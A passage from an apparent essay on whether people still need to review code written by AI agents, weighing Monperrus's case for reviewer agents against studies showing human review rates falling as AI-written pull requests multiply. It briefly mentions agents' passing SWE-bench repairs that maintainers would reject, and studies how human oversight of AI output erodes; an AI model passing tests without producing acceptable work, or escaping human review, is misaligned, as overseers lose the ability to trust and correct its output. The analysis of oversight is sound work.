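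Monperrus also argues against the common compromise in which agents write the code and people must approve it. Agents produce plausible code faster than anyone can study it, so people start approving whatever looks right and passes the tests. Developers then wait for approvals that give them little protection. Monperrus would have a separate agent review each change and call in a person only when that agent is uncertain or the change is risky. People would still decide on new architecture, regulated code that needs a legally responsible person, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has received.

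His attack on the compromise is stronger than the rest of his argument. His evidence on the quality of agents' reviews comes mainly from two papers from 2022 and 2023, which are too old to establish what current agents can do. He also cites scores above 80% on SWE-bench, although METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' passing repairs. He suggests requiring several agents to agree in order to catch what one reviewer misses, but in experiments, adding copies of one model has improved accuracy only a little.

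In response to the concern about architecture, Monperrus argues that people should protect it through design documents and separate reviews, because they rarely protect it when reading individual changes. This fits the evidence from Bun, where Sumner settled the main design questions before the agents started. By this argument, a team that stops reading individual changes needs another way to protect the architecture.

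### Intent, accountability and understanding

An agent can't check code against a requirement nobody has told it about. Monperrus concedes this by leaving changes that depend on such requirements to people, but his system needs some way to recognise those changes, and an agent that has never heard of a requirement has no reason to be uncertain. If the shop's owner has privately promised one customer a lifelong discount, a reviewer agent may confidently approve a change that removes it. A human reviewer who hasn't heard of the promise would do the same, so this is mainly a reason for the owner to check the specification and try the result.

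People may also be needed for accountability. If a change exposes customers' addresses, the law or company policy may require a named person to answer for the decision to release it. Monperrus replies that ethical questions belong in the requirements and in monitoring after release, though he would still have agents pass risky changes to people. This seems workable as long as the person who signs has the time and knowledge to refuse, which is less likely when every change needs a signature.

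The objection that programmers will lose their understanding of the code is harder to answer. They learn a codebase partly by reading each other's changes, and someone has to understand it when the agents fail. Monperrus proposes that agents write explanations with every merge, but he admits that teams may lose the informal conversations that pass on experience. Sumner partly avoided the problem by keeping the Rust code so close to the Zig that anyone who knew the old version could follow the new one, but new software has no earlier version to follow.

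It isn't yet clear how much less code people now read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 points lower, but the gap vanished after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it came from a small number of prolific people. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, and later fell below 30%.

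*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects were closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got theirs approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. If that holds generally, reviewers look least closely at changes from the people who probably know the code least. A recorded review also doesn't prove that the reviewer understood the change, so these figures may overstate how well people know the code.

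### What happened to review at one company

In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The paper attributes roughly a 1.5-fold increase to the use of AI, but developers chose when to adopt it, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

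The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed automatically by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The total number of pull requests roughly tripled. The number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, so people didn't review less, but the number with no human review rose about ninefold. These figures are rough because the starting points for the shares and the total may not match exactly.

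He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but the share of pull requests that developers didn't merge grew from 9% to 15%. Because the total number of pull requests also rose, about five times as many were abandoned or rejected. Reverts didn't indicate a sudden drop in quality, since the share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

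This gives Monperrus some support, since the company moved much of its review to AI without an obvious increase in reverted code. But a fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it and decides to undo the change. The researchers had no data on incidents or maintainability, and they warn that the company may have labelled safer changes as AI-written.

### Where people should spend their attention

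The median reviewer at the company commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change. If that is roughly what people can manage, asking them to approve more pull requests will mostly produce approvals without comment. He and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can be merged without human review, and to keep track of code that nobody reads any more.

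Reading a design takes far less time than reading the code that follows from it. If a careful reader gets through 400 changed lines an hour, Abenhaïm's 35,513 inserted and deleted lines would take about 89 hours, and the million lines added to Bun would take about 2,500, more than a year of full-time work. Abenhaïm's 55-page specification might take three hours. The intent and the design therefore deserve close human attention on any large job, and skimming the specification probably lost Abenhaïm more time than it saved.

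Trying the result also takes little effort, and would have revealed the missing ruler in seconds. Reviewers should first read line by line the code where a rare fault could do serious damage and there is no good way to check whether the output is correct, such as code that handles payments or access to customers' data.

People can also read a random sample of the remaining changes to find out what the reviewer agents miss. If they find no serious faults in a sample of 60, and would have recognised any that were there, probably fewer than 5% of the remaining changes have a serious fault. Twenty people could read that sample in a month by reviewing three pull requests each.
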